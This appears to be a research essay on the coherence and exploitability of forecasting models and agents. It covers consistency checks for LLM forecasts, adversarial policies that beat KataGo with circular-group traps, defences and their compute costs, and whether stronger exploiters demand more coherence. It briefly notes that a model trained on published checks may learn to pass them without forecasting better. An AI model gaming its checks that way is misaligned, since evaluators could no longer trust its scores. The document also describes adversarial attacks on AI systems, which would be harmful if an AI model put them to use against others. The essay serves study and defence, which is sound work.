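GPT-4o then turned these questions into sets with known logical connections. Given one question about whether the United States will pass a certain law and another about whether Canada will adopt a certain policy, it might write a third about whether both will happen. In further calls, GPT-4o removed sets whose wording didn't match the intended logic. The forecaster answered each question separately, so it couldn't adjust one answer to fit another.

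The researchers tested 15 forecasters built from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview. Some gave only a number, while others wrote out their reasoning first. Each forecaster answered 500 sets of questions for each of ten checks, except o1-preview, which answered 50 per check because of its cost.

### Computing a guaranteed profit

The first score is the profit an exploiter could guarantee from a market maker whose starting prices are the model's probabilities. The market maker uses Hanson's logarithmic rule with $b = 1$, so its prices move as the exploiter trades. An exploiter who moves the price of a claim from $q$ to $p$ gains $\ln(p/q)$ if the claim is true and $\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$ if it is false.

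Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, and the exploiter moves both prices to 0.5. If it rains, the exploiter loses ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 on the rain claim and gains ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.223 on the no-rain claim, for a net gain of 0.041. If it doesn't rain, the exploiter gains 0.223 on the rain claim and loses 0.182 on the no-rain claim, so the net gain is the same.

For a claim priced at $a$ and its negation priced at $b$, the largest guaranteed profit is

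$$-2\ln\!\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)}+\sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right).$$

With both prices at 0.6, this is $-2\ln(2\sqrt{0.24})$, or 0.041, so the exploiter can't do better than in the example.

Prices of 0.5 and 0.6 score 0.010, and Paleka and colleagues count any score of at least 0.01 as a violation. Prices of 0.89 and 0.01 score 0.057. Both pairs have a neutral rate of 0.05 because their totals differ from 1 by 0.1, but the second pair scores higher because the logarithmic rule penalises errors more heavily near 0 and 1.

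The second score is statistical and compares the model with an imaginary forecaster that simulates the world 400 times and reports how often each event happens. Chance alone would make this forecaster slightly inconsistent. For two prices of 0.6, the total is too high by 0.2, which is about 5.8 times the standard deviation expected from chance. The researchers count anything above 2.58 standard deviations as a violation.

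### A loss for incoherent probabilities

Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, measure incoherence without a market. They take the smallest total loss $\sum_i \ell(p_i,q_i)$ between the stated probabilities $q_i$ and any coherent probabilities $p_i$. One of their choices for $\ell$ is the binary Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\ell(p,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

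By Kroer and colleagues' result for Hanson's rule, this loss equals the guaranteed profit that Paleka and colleagues compute for unconditional claims.

The choice of loss affects the corrected probabilities. Suppose a model gives the same claim a probability of 0.5 in one wording and 0.9 in another, or odds of 1 and 9. Minimizing the loss above gives odds of 3 (their geometric mean), which is a probability of 0.75. If we swap $p$ and $q$ in the formula, minimizing it gives the ordinary average of the probabilities, 0.70. Hess and Levine show that the swapped version suits experts who each report a frequency from independent trials, provided that experts with more trials get more weight.

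They also suggest using such losses to look for beliefs inside a language model. A probe, a small program that reads the model's internal state, would learn to output probabilities that are coherent across many related claims. If the loss stayed large, the model might have no settled beliefs about those claims, or the probe might have failed to find them.

### Consistency and later accuracy

Once the outcomes were known, Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's consistency with its Brier score. They left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 0.5. For each check, the table shows the correlation between the guaranteed-profit score and the Brier score, and how often o1-mini violated it on questions from the forecasting sites. It also shows which checks a forecaster would pass by always answering 0.5.

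| Check | Condition | Does 0.5 pass? | o1-mini violations | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | $p(A)+p(\text{not }A)=1$ | Yes | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Equal prices for equivalent claims | Yes | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | $p(A)\le p(B)$ if A implies B | Yes | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And–or | $p(A)+p(B)=p(A\text{ or }B)+p(A\text{ and }B)$ | Yes | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
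| And | $p(A\text{ and }B)$ within the limits set by $p(A)$ and $p(B)$ | Yes | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | $p(A\text{ or }B)$ within the limits set by $p(A)$ and $p(B)$ | Yes | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | $p(A\text{ or }B)=p(A)+p(B\text{ but not }A)$ | No | 60% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | $p(A)\,p(B \mid A)=p(A\text{ and }B)$ | No | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three claims | No | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
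| Expected evidence | $p(A)$ is the average of $p(A \mid B)$ and $p(A \mid \text{not }B)$, weighted by the chance of each condition | Yes | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

The two conditional checks predict accuracy best on both sets of questions. This may be partly because a forecaster can't pass them by staying near 0.5.

Averaged over all ten checks, the guaranteed-profit score correlates with the Brier score at 0.62 on questions from the forecasting sites and 0.49 on news questions. The statistical score's correlations are 0.85 and 0.66, respectively. But a model's error rate on a general knowledge test also correlates with its Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38, so part of the link between consistency and accuracy probably reflects general ability. There were also at most 15 forecasters to compare.

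Andrews and Sarkar found a similar link in 15 mostly newer models that forecast stock returns. Ranking the models by neutral rate gives nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91. However, large differences in coherence went with small differences in accuracy. The neutral rates ranged from 0.002 to 0.199, a factor of about 100, while the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

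Consistency scores are most useful for forecasts that nobody can check yet. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 sets of questions about events up to 2028.

### Repairing forecasts by trading against them

Calculating the exploiter's profit also gives the consistent prices that its trades would produce. Paleka and colleagues used this to build ArbitrageForecaster, which generates related questions, gets a model's answers and returns a corrected probability for the original question.

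One round of correction doesn't guarantee consistency. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program corrects the first answer to about 0.55 by comparing it with the second, and the second to about 0.65 by comparing it with the third. The two corrected answers still differ, so the researchers applied the program to its own output several times.

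The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini on news questions after four rounds. Lower numbers are better in every column.

| Check used for repair | Score on that check, before and after | Average score on all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

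Each repair made the model more consistent on the check it targeted. But repairing negation made the model less consistent on average and less accurate. The other two repairs improved accuracy slightly, and Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't reliably improve accuracy. Using all ten checks would take 49 model calls per question for one round. Four rounds would take millions of calls per question and cost about $2,500, even with a cheap model.

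### Model size and reasoning

The clearest evidence that coherence improves with size comes from small models. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) tested five families of models with up to about 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), all trained only to predict text. It measured how much a piece of evidence, such as a preference for social observers, changed the odds a model gave to one favourite author over another. It compared this with the change that Bayes' rule requires, given the model's own probabilities for the evidence.

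The correlation between actual and required changes rose with model size, for example from 0.66 for a Llama 3 model with 1.2 billion parameters to 0.74 for one with 8 billion. Across all the models, it was closely related to the logarithm of size ($r = 0.91$). However, a model that made every change half as large as required would still get a perfect correlation, and all the models did change their odds too little, typically by less than half the required amount.

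Newer models don't follow such a simple pattern. Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, and the most coherent was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from August 2025, ahead of later models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. They used each provider's default reasoning settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on a harder task. In one example, a model reads reports from several news sources about whether a textile plant will close, together with the sources' track records. In separate sessions, it estimates the chance that the plant will close, the chance that one source is careful, and the chance of closure if that source is careful or careless. The right answers satisfy

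$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307,$$

where 0.258 is the chance that the source is careful and 0.307 is the overall chance of closure.

On average, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the totals implied by their other answers by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, respectively. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller and faster model, was about three times as inconsistent as Opus, measured in log-odds. The models generally passed simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1.

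More reasoning didn't help on this test. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while Grok 4.7, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash used 4,400 to 7,200 and were less coherent. These models differ in many other ways, so Potash also asked some questions in three wordings. The wordings that led a model to reason longer didn't make its answers noticeably more or less coherent. This is better evidence than the comparison between models, but it only covers natural variation in reasoning length, so it doesn't show what would happen with a much larger reasoning budget.

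Rewording the questions also helped separate unstable answers from contradictions that persisted. GLM and Gemini were equally inconsistent on average, but GLM's errors mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would remove much of its inconsistency. More of Gemini's errors persisted across wordings.

A model's measured coherence also depends on how researchers read its probabilities. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it didn't. The two probabilities should sum to 1. Their sum was off by 0.293 on average when the researchers took them from the model's probabilities for its next word, and by 0.122 when the model wrote them out. For Jev, a model that its developer trained to return probabilities instead of text, the sum was off by 0.064.

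### Coherence in choices

Results on preferences also depend on the test. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that preference cycles become rarer as models grow, and that the largest models had them in fewer than 1% of the three-option sets tested. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods. Its average score on Afriat's consistency index was above 0.997, higher than people's scores in comparable experiments. But the experiment used few budgets, and a later study found that giving models roles such as "economist" made their choices much less consistent.

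*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applied a stricter standard. If a model chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 90% of the time. Every model tested violated this rule significantly on every dataset, and random noise around a single ranking couldn't explain the violations. This finding is compatible with the low rate of cycles, because a model that chose A over C only 60% of the time would break the rule without having a cycle for a money pump to exploit.

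*Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested language models' preferences between systematically varied versions of statements, with reasoning on and off. Reasoning affected coherence more than model size did. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3% for coherence and the larger GPT-5.4 scored 58.6%. Together, these studies don't support a general rule that larger models are more coherent.

### Passing the checks without being right

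Consistent answers can still be wrong, and an inconsistency proves only that at least one answer is wrong, not which one. In Potash's test, direct answers were about two to five times as inaccurate when they clearly conflicted with the model's other answers. Yet the total implied by those other answers was closer to the truth than the direct answer in less than half of all cases.

A fixed list of checks is also a weak exploiter. A forecaster that always answers 0.5 passes seven of the ten checks. None of the ten compares more than four prices at once, so they would not detect the incoherence in the doctor's six prices for genes and pairs of genes. Andrews and Sarkar's linear program finds the best book against all the prices it receives, but someone still has to choose which questions to ask the forecaster.

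A real exploiter could also choose how to ask its questions. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one prompt, its incoherence almost disappeared. When they asked about one event at a time and added an irrelevant note, its incoherence could rise tenfold. One of the most effective notes was from a user who admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. An exploiter can make a Dutch book against a model that moves towards 70% on both a claim and its negation.

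A model trained on a published list of checks might learn to pass them without forecasting any better. This happened when ArbitrageForecaster made forecasts for questions and their negations more consistent. Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing checks at random during training, or using an opponent that generates checks the model is likely to fail.

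## Superhuman Go programs and cheaper opponents

An exploiter that learns from an agent's mistakes can find errors that nobody thought to check for. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained one against KataGo, a freely available program that can play the board game Go far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and to capture groups of enemy stones by enclosing them. The exploiter beats KataGo in nearly every game, even though it was trained with a small fraction of KataGo's training compute and loses to human amateurs.

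### Training against a single opponent

KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses the network to examine possible continuations. Visits measure the amount of search, and are roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

Wang and colleagues trained their exploiters only on games against frozen copies of KataGo, which couldn't learn from their losses. An exploiter could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but it couldn't see the numbers inside the network. Each exploiter began by playing random moves, so the researchers first matched it with early versions of KataGo and switched to stronger ones as it improved.

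The researchers' first exploiter was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the exploiter was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After the researchers restricted when KataGo could pass, this exploiter lost all 1,000 of its next games.

They trained a second exploiter against KataGo with the new rule. The table shows how it did against the ordinary version.

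| KataGo's visits per move | Exploiter's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. In the last row, KataGo lost most games despite searching about 17,000 times as much as the exploiter, which used only 600 visits per move. Even more search may not be enough, since the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists five games with positions in which KataGo missed the correct move after a billion visits.

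The second exploiter took 2,223 GPU-days to train (a GPU-day is one V100 chip running for a day). Wang and colleagues estimated that this was 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later raised the estimate of KataGo's training compute, which lowers the share to 10%. An exact copy of KataGo would win half its games against KataGo, so an exploiter never needs more than 100% of KataGo's training compute to break even. The 10% is also only an upper bound on the share needed, because a better training method might use less.

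### Groups that form a circle

The exploiter lures KataGo into building a large group of stones in a loop around a small group of the exploiter's own, then surrounds the loop and captures it. KataGo could prevent this by capturing the small group first, which an amateur would easily see. But it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the loop.

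Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely cause. When a program only plays an opponent with the same strength and habits, some kinds of position rarely come up. The network can then learn a way of judging whether groups are safe that works in ordinary games but fails on circular groups.

People can use the exploit with hardly any computation, although finding it took thousands of GPU-days. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned it from the exploiter's games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would be enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

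Beating KataGo by ordinary means is much harder. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one, as the Korean journalist 강 reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). But Shin received a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points. He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

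### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of protecting a Go program by training new exploiters against each finished version. The table shows their results and an earlier result from Wang and colleagues for May 2023. The third column gives the exploiter's training compute as a share of the program's.

| Defence | Program's visits | Exploiter's compute | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
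| Practice positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
| Nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
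| Different type of network | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

KataGo's developer introduced the first defence in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions with circular groups. That share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, KataGo with only 32 visits per move won all 50 test games against the original exploiter. But exploiters that were trained further found other circular positions that KataGo misjudged. One exploiter instead got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where a rule against repeating positions prevents it from recapturing. This works less well when KataGo searches more.

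For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest exploiter and training the exploiter against the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. The final program lost only a few percent of its games to exploiters from earlier rounds, but the last exploiter won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. Another exploiter, which used only 5% as much compute as the program and never played the intermediate versions, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defence also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the original KataGo won 66% of games against the defended program when both used 4,096 visits.

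The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the convolutional design caused the weakness. The new program trained for only 563 GPU-days and reached about the level of top humans. The exploiter trained against it used more total compute than the program did, so this result isn't evidence that an exploiter can win with less compute than its target. But it shows that the weakness isn't limited to convolutional networks. Even the original exploiter, which had never trained against the new program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

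The shares in the table include all of an exploiter's earlier training. Updating an existing exploiter can take far less compute. The exploiter that beat the May 2024 version of KataGo needed only about 290 GPU-days more than the 2023 exploiter it started from, or 0.7% of KataGo's total.

Defending against known exploiters takes much less compute than finding them. In the nine-round experiment, training the exploiters took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to withstand them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that a large enough collection of exploits might make a Go program safe, if researchers can find them with less compute. But the program learns very little from each exploit. Changing the size of the circle or the shape of the group inside it was enough to beat the defended programs, though such changes make little difference to a human.

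Since these tests, KataGo's main training run has begun moving to transformer networks, starting in August 2026, according to its training website. The site describes them as stronger and more efficient but doesn't report any tests against newly trained exploiters. Tseng and colleagues' experiment suggests that the switch alone won't remove the weakness, although their transformer had far less training.

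The same month, the Go champion Ke Jie said that people can now beat top programs by "playing dumb", even with a nine-stone handicap, according to 凤凰网科技's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His description sounds like the circular trick, but it is an anecdote and doesn't show which versions are vulnerable.

### When both sides double their compute

A ratio such as 10% compares the two budgets at one moment and doesn't determine who gains when both grow. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied this for language models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, mostly on tasks such as recognising spam. The defender uses compute to train the model on examples of attacks, and the attacker uses it to try to make the model fail.

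For the spam task, they estimated how much compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. At every model size they studied, when the defender doubled its compute, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling its own. If both sides double their compute, the attacker succeeds more often. If each doubling by the defender meant that the attacker needed 1.5 times as much compute, then after ten doublings the defender would use about 1,000 times its original compute, while the attacker would need only about 58 times its own.

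This comparison holds model size fixed. Larger models didn't reliably resist attacks better without training against them, but with that training, the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually take less compute than attack if this trend continues. That prediction extrapolates beyond the models they tested, and defenders did worse when the attack differed from those used in training.

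The Go results don't show which side gains when both get more compute. KataGo's total training compute rose from about 21,700 GPU-days in mid-2022 to 41,500 in May 2024, a factor of 1.9. The compute behind the exploiters of these two versions rose by a factor of only 1.65, so their slower growth in compute confounds the fall in their win rate at 4,096 visits, from 97% to 75%. Also, less than 1% of KataGo's self-play games started from the special positions, so most of its extra compute went into ordinary play.

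### Exploitable without being incoherent

Game theorists define an agent's exploitability as how much more its best possible opponent wins than perfect play by both sides would give that opponent. If $u(\sigma,\pi)$ is the average result of strategy $\sigma$ against the agent's strategy $\pi$, and $v$ is the opponent's average result when both sides play perfectly, the exploitability is

$$\max_\sigma u(\sigma,\pi) - v.$$

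If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and each side plays black half the time, then $v$ is 0.5. An exploiter wins 97% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.47. Nobody can compute the exact value, because Go has around $10^{172}$ possible positions.

An agent can be perfectly coherent and still highly exploitable. Suppose a program always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors because it assigns a probability of 0.9 to its opponent playing scissors and 0.05 to each of the other moves. These probabilities add up to 1, and rock is the best choice if they are right. But an opponent who always plays paper wins every round.

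KataGo's losses are similar. If it gives itself a 99% chance of winning and the exploiter 1%, those probabilities are coherent but badly wrong. Its preferences can also be consistent, since it can prefer winning to losing throughout. The results form a cycle in which the exploiter beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the exploiter. But that isn't enough for a money pump, which needs a cycle in one agent's preferences.

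KataGo's network learns to predict the results of its self-play games, in which neither side plays perfectly. Its estimate of 99% would be incoherent, like a price of 0.1 on a digit of π, if it were instead a price for the mathematical claim that KataGo wins under perfect play by both sides.

These losses matter for the weaker standards that limit an exploiter's compute, even though they aren't Dutch books. Suppose KataGo sold bets at its estimates, and a gambler bought one bet on the exploiter at 0.01 in every game. At 4,096 visits, the gambler would gain about 0.96 per game on average. If KataGo never changed its prices, it would therefore fail the standards of both game-theoretic probability and logical induction.

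The experiments also show that a generally strong agent can still lose to a weaker exploiter. The exploiter here had less training compute, searched less and played worse against other opponents. KataGo is strong on average across the positions that come up in ordinary games, but the exploiter can steer the game towards positions where KataGo is weak. Similarly, a predictor that is accurate on average can lose to an exploiter that chooses which cases to bet on.

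The exploiter had two advantages that it might lack elsewhere. First, KataGo couldn't learn during the games, whereas logical inductors and the agents of Oesterheld and colleagues keep learning from their losses. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program that updates itself while an exploiter trains might be harder to beat, but they didn't test this. Second, the exploiter could practise against KataGo for as long as its compute lasted without losing money, whereas practice against a real trader or company could be expensive.

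An exploiter may need less training against its target if it has practised on a similar agent. Wang and colleagues' exploiter trained only against KataGo, but it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Human players who had learned the circular trick beat both programs.

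## Whether more compute on both sides raises the coherence an agent needs

The Go experiments don't settle who gains when an agent and its exploiters both get more compute. The answer depends partly on whether becoming more coherent means withstanding a larger class of exploiters or losing less to the exploiters that can already profit from the agent.

For example, only an exploiter that combines all six of the doctor's prices for genes and pairs of genes can make a Dutch book, and it gains at least 0.20. If the doctor raises the price for each gene from 0.60 to 0.66, the guaranteed gain falls to 0.02, but the same exploiters can still collect it. Many measures of incoherence, including the one in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, depend only on the size of the loss.

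Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola (2009), in *A Computational View of Market Efficiency*, call a market efficient with respect to some amount of time or memory if no strategy within that limit makes a profit. Suppose a price moves up or down by 1 each day. The first two moves are random, and the third is their product, so it is up if the first two went the same way and down if they didn't. The pattern then repeats with new random moves. A trader that remembers only one day can't beat chance. A trader that remembers two days can profit by always betting on the product of the last two moves, which wins every third bet and breaks even on average on the others. A similar market exists for every memory length, so safety from exploiters with a given amount of memory doesn't guarantee safety from those with slightly more.

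### Efficiency relative to an observer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, argued in articles for the reference site Arbital that more capable agents will look more coherent. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to an observer if the observer can't predict any systematic error in the agent's estimates or think of a better strategy for the agent's goals. A superintelligent AI wouldn't know exactly how many hydrogen atoms are in a star, but we shouldn't expect to know that its estimate is 10% too high, because the AI could follow our reasoning and correct the estimate. Yudkowsky compares this to the prices of heavily traded shares, which are often wrong, though hardly anyone can reliably predict in which direction.

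This standard gets stricter as observers gain compute, because they can then predict more errors. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* gives a reason to expect agents to meet it. Programmers, training methods and the agent itself will all tend to remove behaviour that visibly wastes resources, such as paying a dean 60 dollars to end up with the original contract, even if none of them cares about coherence as such. *Agency and Coherence* makes a similar argument about replicators that start with random reflexes. Selection favours replicators that never undo their own work, because they reach useful states more often, and other replicators gain an incentive to exploit those that do. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* proposes creating this pressure deliberately by training language models against exploiters of limited size.

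Yudkowsky doesn't expect perfect coherence, which would take too much computation. Suppose B is a lemma that helps prove a theorem A. An agent asked only about A might give it a probability of 0.6, then give "A and B" 0.7 because the lemma suggests a proof. The probability of "A and B" should never be higher than that of A. Yudkowsky predicts that people won't be able to identify large errors like this in advance, because an advanced agent can easily remove any error that people can easily predict.

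The argument is stronger when the agent has much more compute than its observers than when both have similar amounts. One commenter on the efficiency article tried to prove that a superintelligence must be efficient at everything by assuming it can always predict its own remaining errors better than people can. But an exploiter with as much time as the agent can run the agent's program and bet against the result, which is why Oesterheld and colleagues' agent needs slightly more time than its rivals.

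A general advantage in skill may not be enough either. Amateurs can see the mistakes that KataGo, a much stronger Go player, makes with circular groups. By contrast, Yudkowsky wrote that an ordinary person should treat a modern chess program as efficient, because it won't make any mistake that the person can recognise.

Yudkowsky himself lists exceptions. An agent may keep errors that never make it worse off, and a system could become powerful by running fixed algorithms with a great deal of compute, without any process that removes its errors. The frozen copies of KataGo fit the second exception fairly well. Another commenter objected that few conclusions about AI safety depend on a system being better than people in every way, and Yudkowsky agreed that people often assume efficiency where a weaker assumption would be enough.

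### Cheaper defences than coherence

Some defences work however much compute the exploiter has. An agent can decline to bet on anything it hasn't worked out, or it can quote separate buying and selling prices. But for a bet on a remote digit of π, only a buying price of 0 and a selling price of 1 are safe before the agent knows the digit, and nobody has a reason to trade at those prices.

A limit on stakes allows the agent to keep trading. Suppose the limit caps an exploiter's guaranteed gain from an error at 100, and finding the error would cost either side 150. Then neither has a reason to look for it. If compute becomes ten times cheaper, the search costs 15, so the error becomes worth exploiting and repairing. More compute can therefore raise the coherence an agent needs without any change in its prices or stakes.

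Many errors may stay out of reach for both sides, even after large increases in compute. *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) argues that traders often can't extract the information in past prices because the computation is too large. It proves that deciding whether a market will reach a given future state is PSPACE-complete in general. Researchers expect such problems to take exponential time. If a problem of size $n$ takes $2^n$ steps, an exploiter with 1,000 times as much compute can handle problems only about 10 units larger.

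An agent might block money pumps without changing its preferences. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid choosing a strategy worse than another available one. His main example is an agent with incomplete preferences. It has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, even if a dollar is added to either one. If it were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to one would make it prefer that one.

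Such an agent might swap the egg for the album, then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option strictly worse than one the agent has already turned down. The agent turned down the egg, so it refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. The policy blocks every money pump that relies on incomplete preferences. It also never requires the agent to act against a preference, as long as the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance what trades it will face, and it can reason backwards from the last trade to the first.

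This is evidence against the claim that stronger exploiters always require more coherent preferences. The agent only has to keep a list of the options it refused and compare new offers with them, and an exploiter with more compute doesn't make that list longer. But it could make the comparisons harder. For example, it might offer a contract whose value depends on the factors of a large number, so the agent can't tell that the contract is worse than the egg. It could also hide later trades and leave the agent with only options worse than one it refused.

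One reply is that a pressure towards coherence is enough for Yudkowsky's argument, even without a theorem. Grace (2021) had already defended a version of this view in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. Incomplete preferences can also leave an agent worse off when there is no exploiter. Suppose an agent has two aims that it can't weigh against each other. It will receive one of two offers with equal probability. The first adds 10 to one aim and takes 1 from the other, and the second does the reverse. The agent may decline either offer when it arrives, but planning to accept whichever comes would add 4.5 to each aim on average. An agent with more compute for planning is more likely to notice this, so some of the pressure towards coherence comes from its own foresight.

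### Reading a logical inductor's prices less often

A polynomial-time trader's time limit grows with the day number. In *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes*, Scott Garrabrant uses this growth to turn a defence against weak traders into one against much stronger ones.

Garrabrant proved that a market satisfying the logical induction criterion for polynomial-time traders can be turned into one that no exponential-time trader can exploit. Day $n$ of the new market uses the prices and the list of proved theorems from day $2^{2^n}$ of the original, so its first four days are the original's days 4, 16, 256 and 65,536.

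To see why, suppose one could. This first trader needs at most $c\,2^{n^c}$ steps on its $n$th day, for some constant $c$. We can then build a second trader for the original market. Each day it checks whether the day's number has the form $2^{2^n}$. If so, it places the first trader's order for day $n$, and otherwise it does nothing.

The second trader runs in polynomial time because $2^n$ eventually outgrows $n^c$, so the day number eventually exceeds the number of steps needed to compute that day's order. For example, if $c = 3$ and $n = 10$, the order takes at most $3 \times 2^{1000}$ steps, and the day number is $2^{1024}$. The second trader makes the same trades at the same prices, so it would exploit the original market, which no polynomial-time trader can do.

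The same method works for other pairs of time limits. The converse fails, because an agent could post good prices on the selected days while its prices on all the other days never converge.

The theorem shows that an agent can withstand a larger class of exploiters by running the same method for longer before it quotes a price. The extra computation is enormous. The fifth price comes from day 4.3 billion of the original market and the tenth from about day $1.8 \times 10^{308}$, and the known algorithm is already impractically slow on early days. The theorem also doesn't guarantee smaller losses to any particular trader.

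### A toy model of search and repair

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose an agent's prices contain $N = 1{,}000{,}000$ possible inconsistencies. The agent repairs $A$ of them and the exploiter inspects $E$. If both choose at random, the number that the exploiter finds unrepaired is about

$$E\left(1-\frac{A}{N}\right).$$

The table shows this number when both sides have the same budget, along with two other ways of searching.

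| Budget of each side | Both search at random | Both search in the same order | Exploiter avoids repaired ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 999 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 500,000 | 250,000 | 0 | 500,000 |
| 900,000 | 90,000 | 0 | 100,000 |

If both sides search at random, equal increases in compute help the exploiter until each side can check half of the inconsistencies, and help the agent after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) use the same formula for software flaws that an attacker finds and a defender misses. They find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where the defending army leaves gaps along its border until it is large enough to cover the whole line.

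If both sides search in the same order, the exploiter finds $\max(0, E-A)$ unrepaired inconsistencies, so it needs a larger budget than the agent to find any. Real searches probably overlap only partly. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools may overlap more than people do in the flaws they find, which would favour the defender. But an exploiter that knows which inconsistencies the agent has repaired can search only the rest.

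The number of repairs the agent needs depends on how much exposure it can tolerate, so the table alone doesn't determine it. To keep the number of exposed inconsistencies at 100 under random search, the agent has to repair 900,000 if the exploiter inspects 1,000, 990,000 if it inspects 10,000, and 999,900 if it inspects all 1,000,000. The agent therefore needs more repairs as the exploiter's compute grows, but the ratio of its budget to the exploiter's falls from 900 to about 1. If a single exposed inconsistency could ruin the agent, it would have to repair practically all of them.

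The agent's eventual advantage also depends on $N$ staying fixed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains that defenders benefit from high investment on both sides because a fixed system has a finite number of flaws. But as an agent becomes more capable, it usually prices more claims, and each new claim can conflict with the old ones. With 1,415 claims there are about a million pairs, and with ten times as many claims there are about 100 million. If each pair is a possible inconsistency and both budgets also grow tenfold, from 500,000 to 5 million, the number exposed under random search rises from 250,000 to 4.75 million. Conflicts among three or more claims would increase $N$ even faster.

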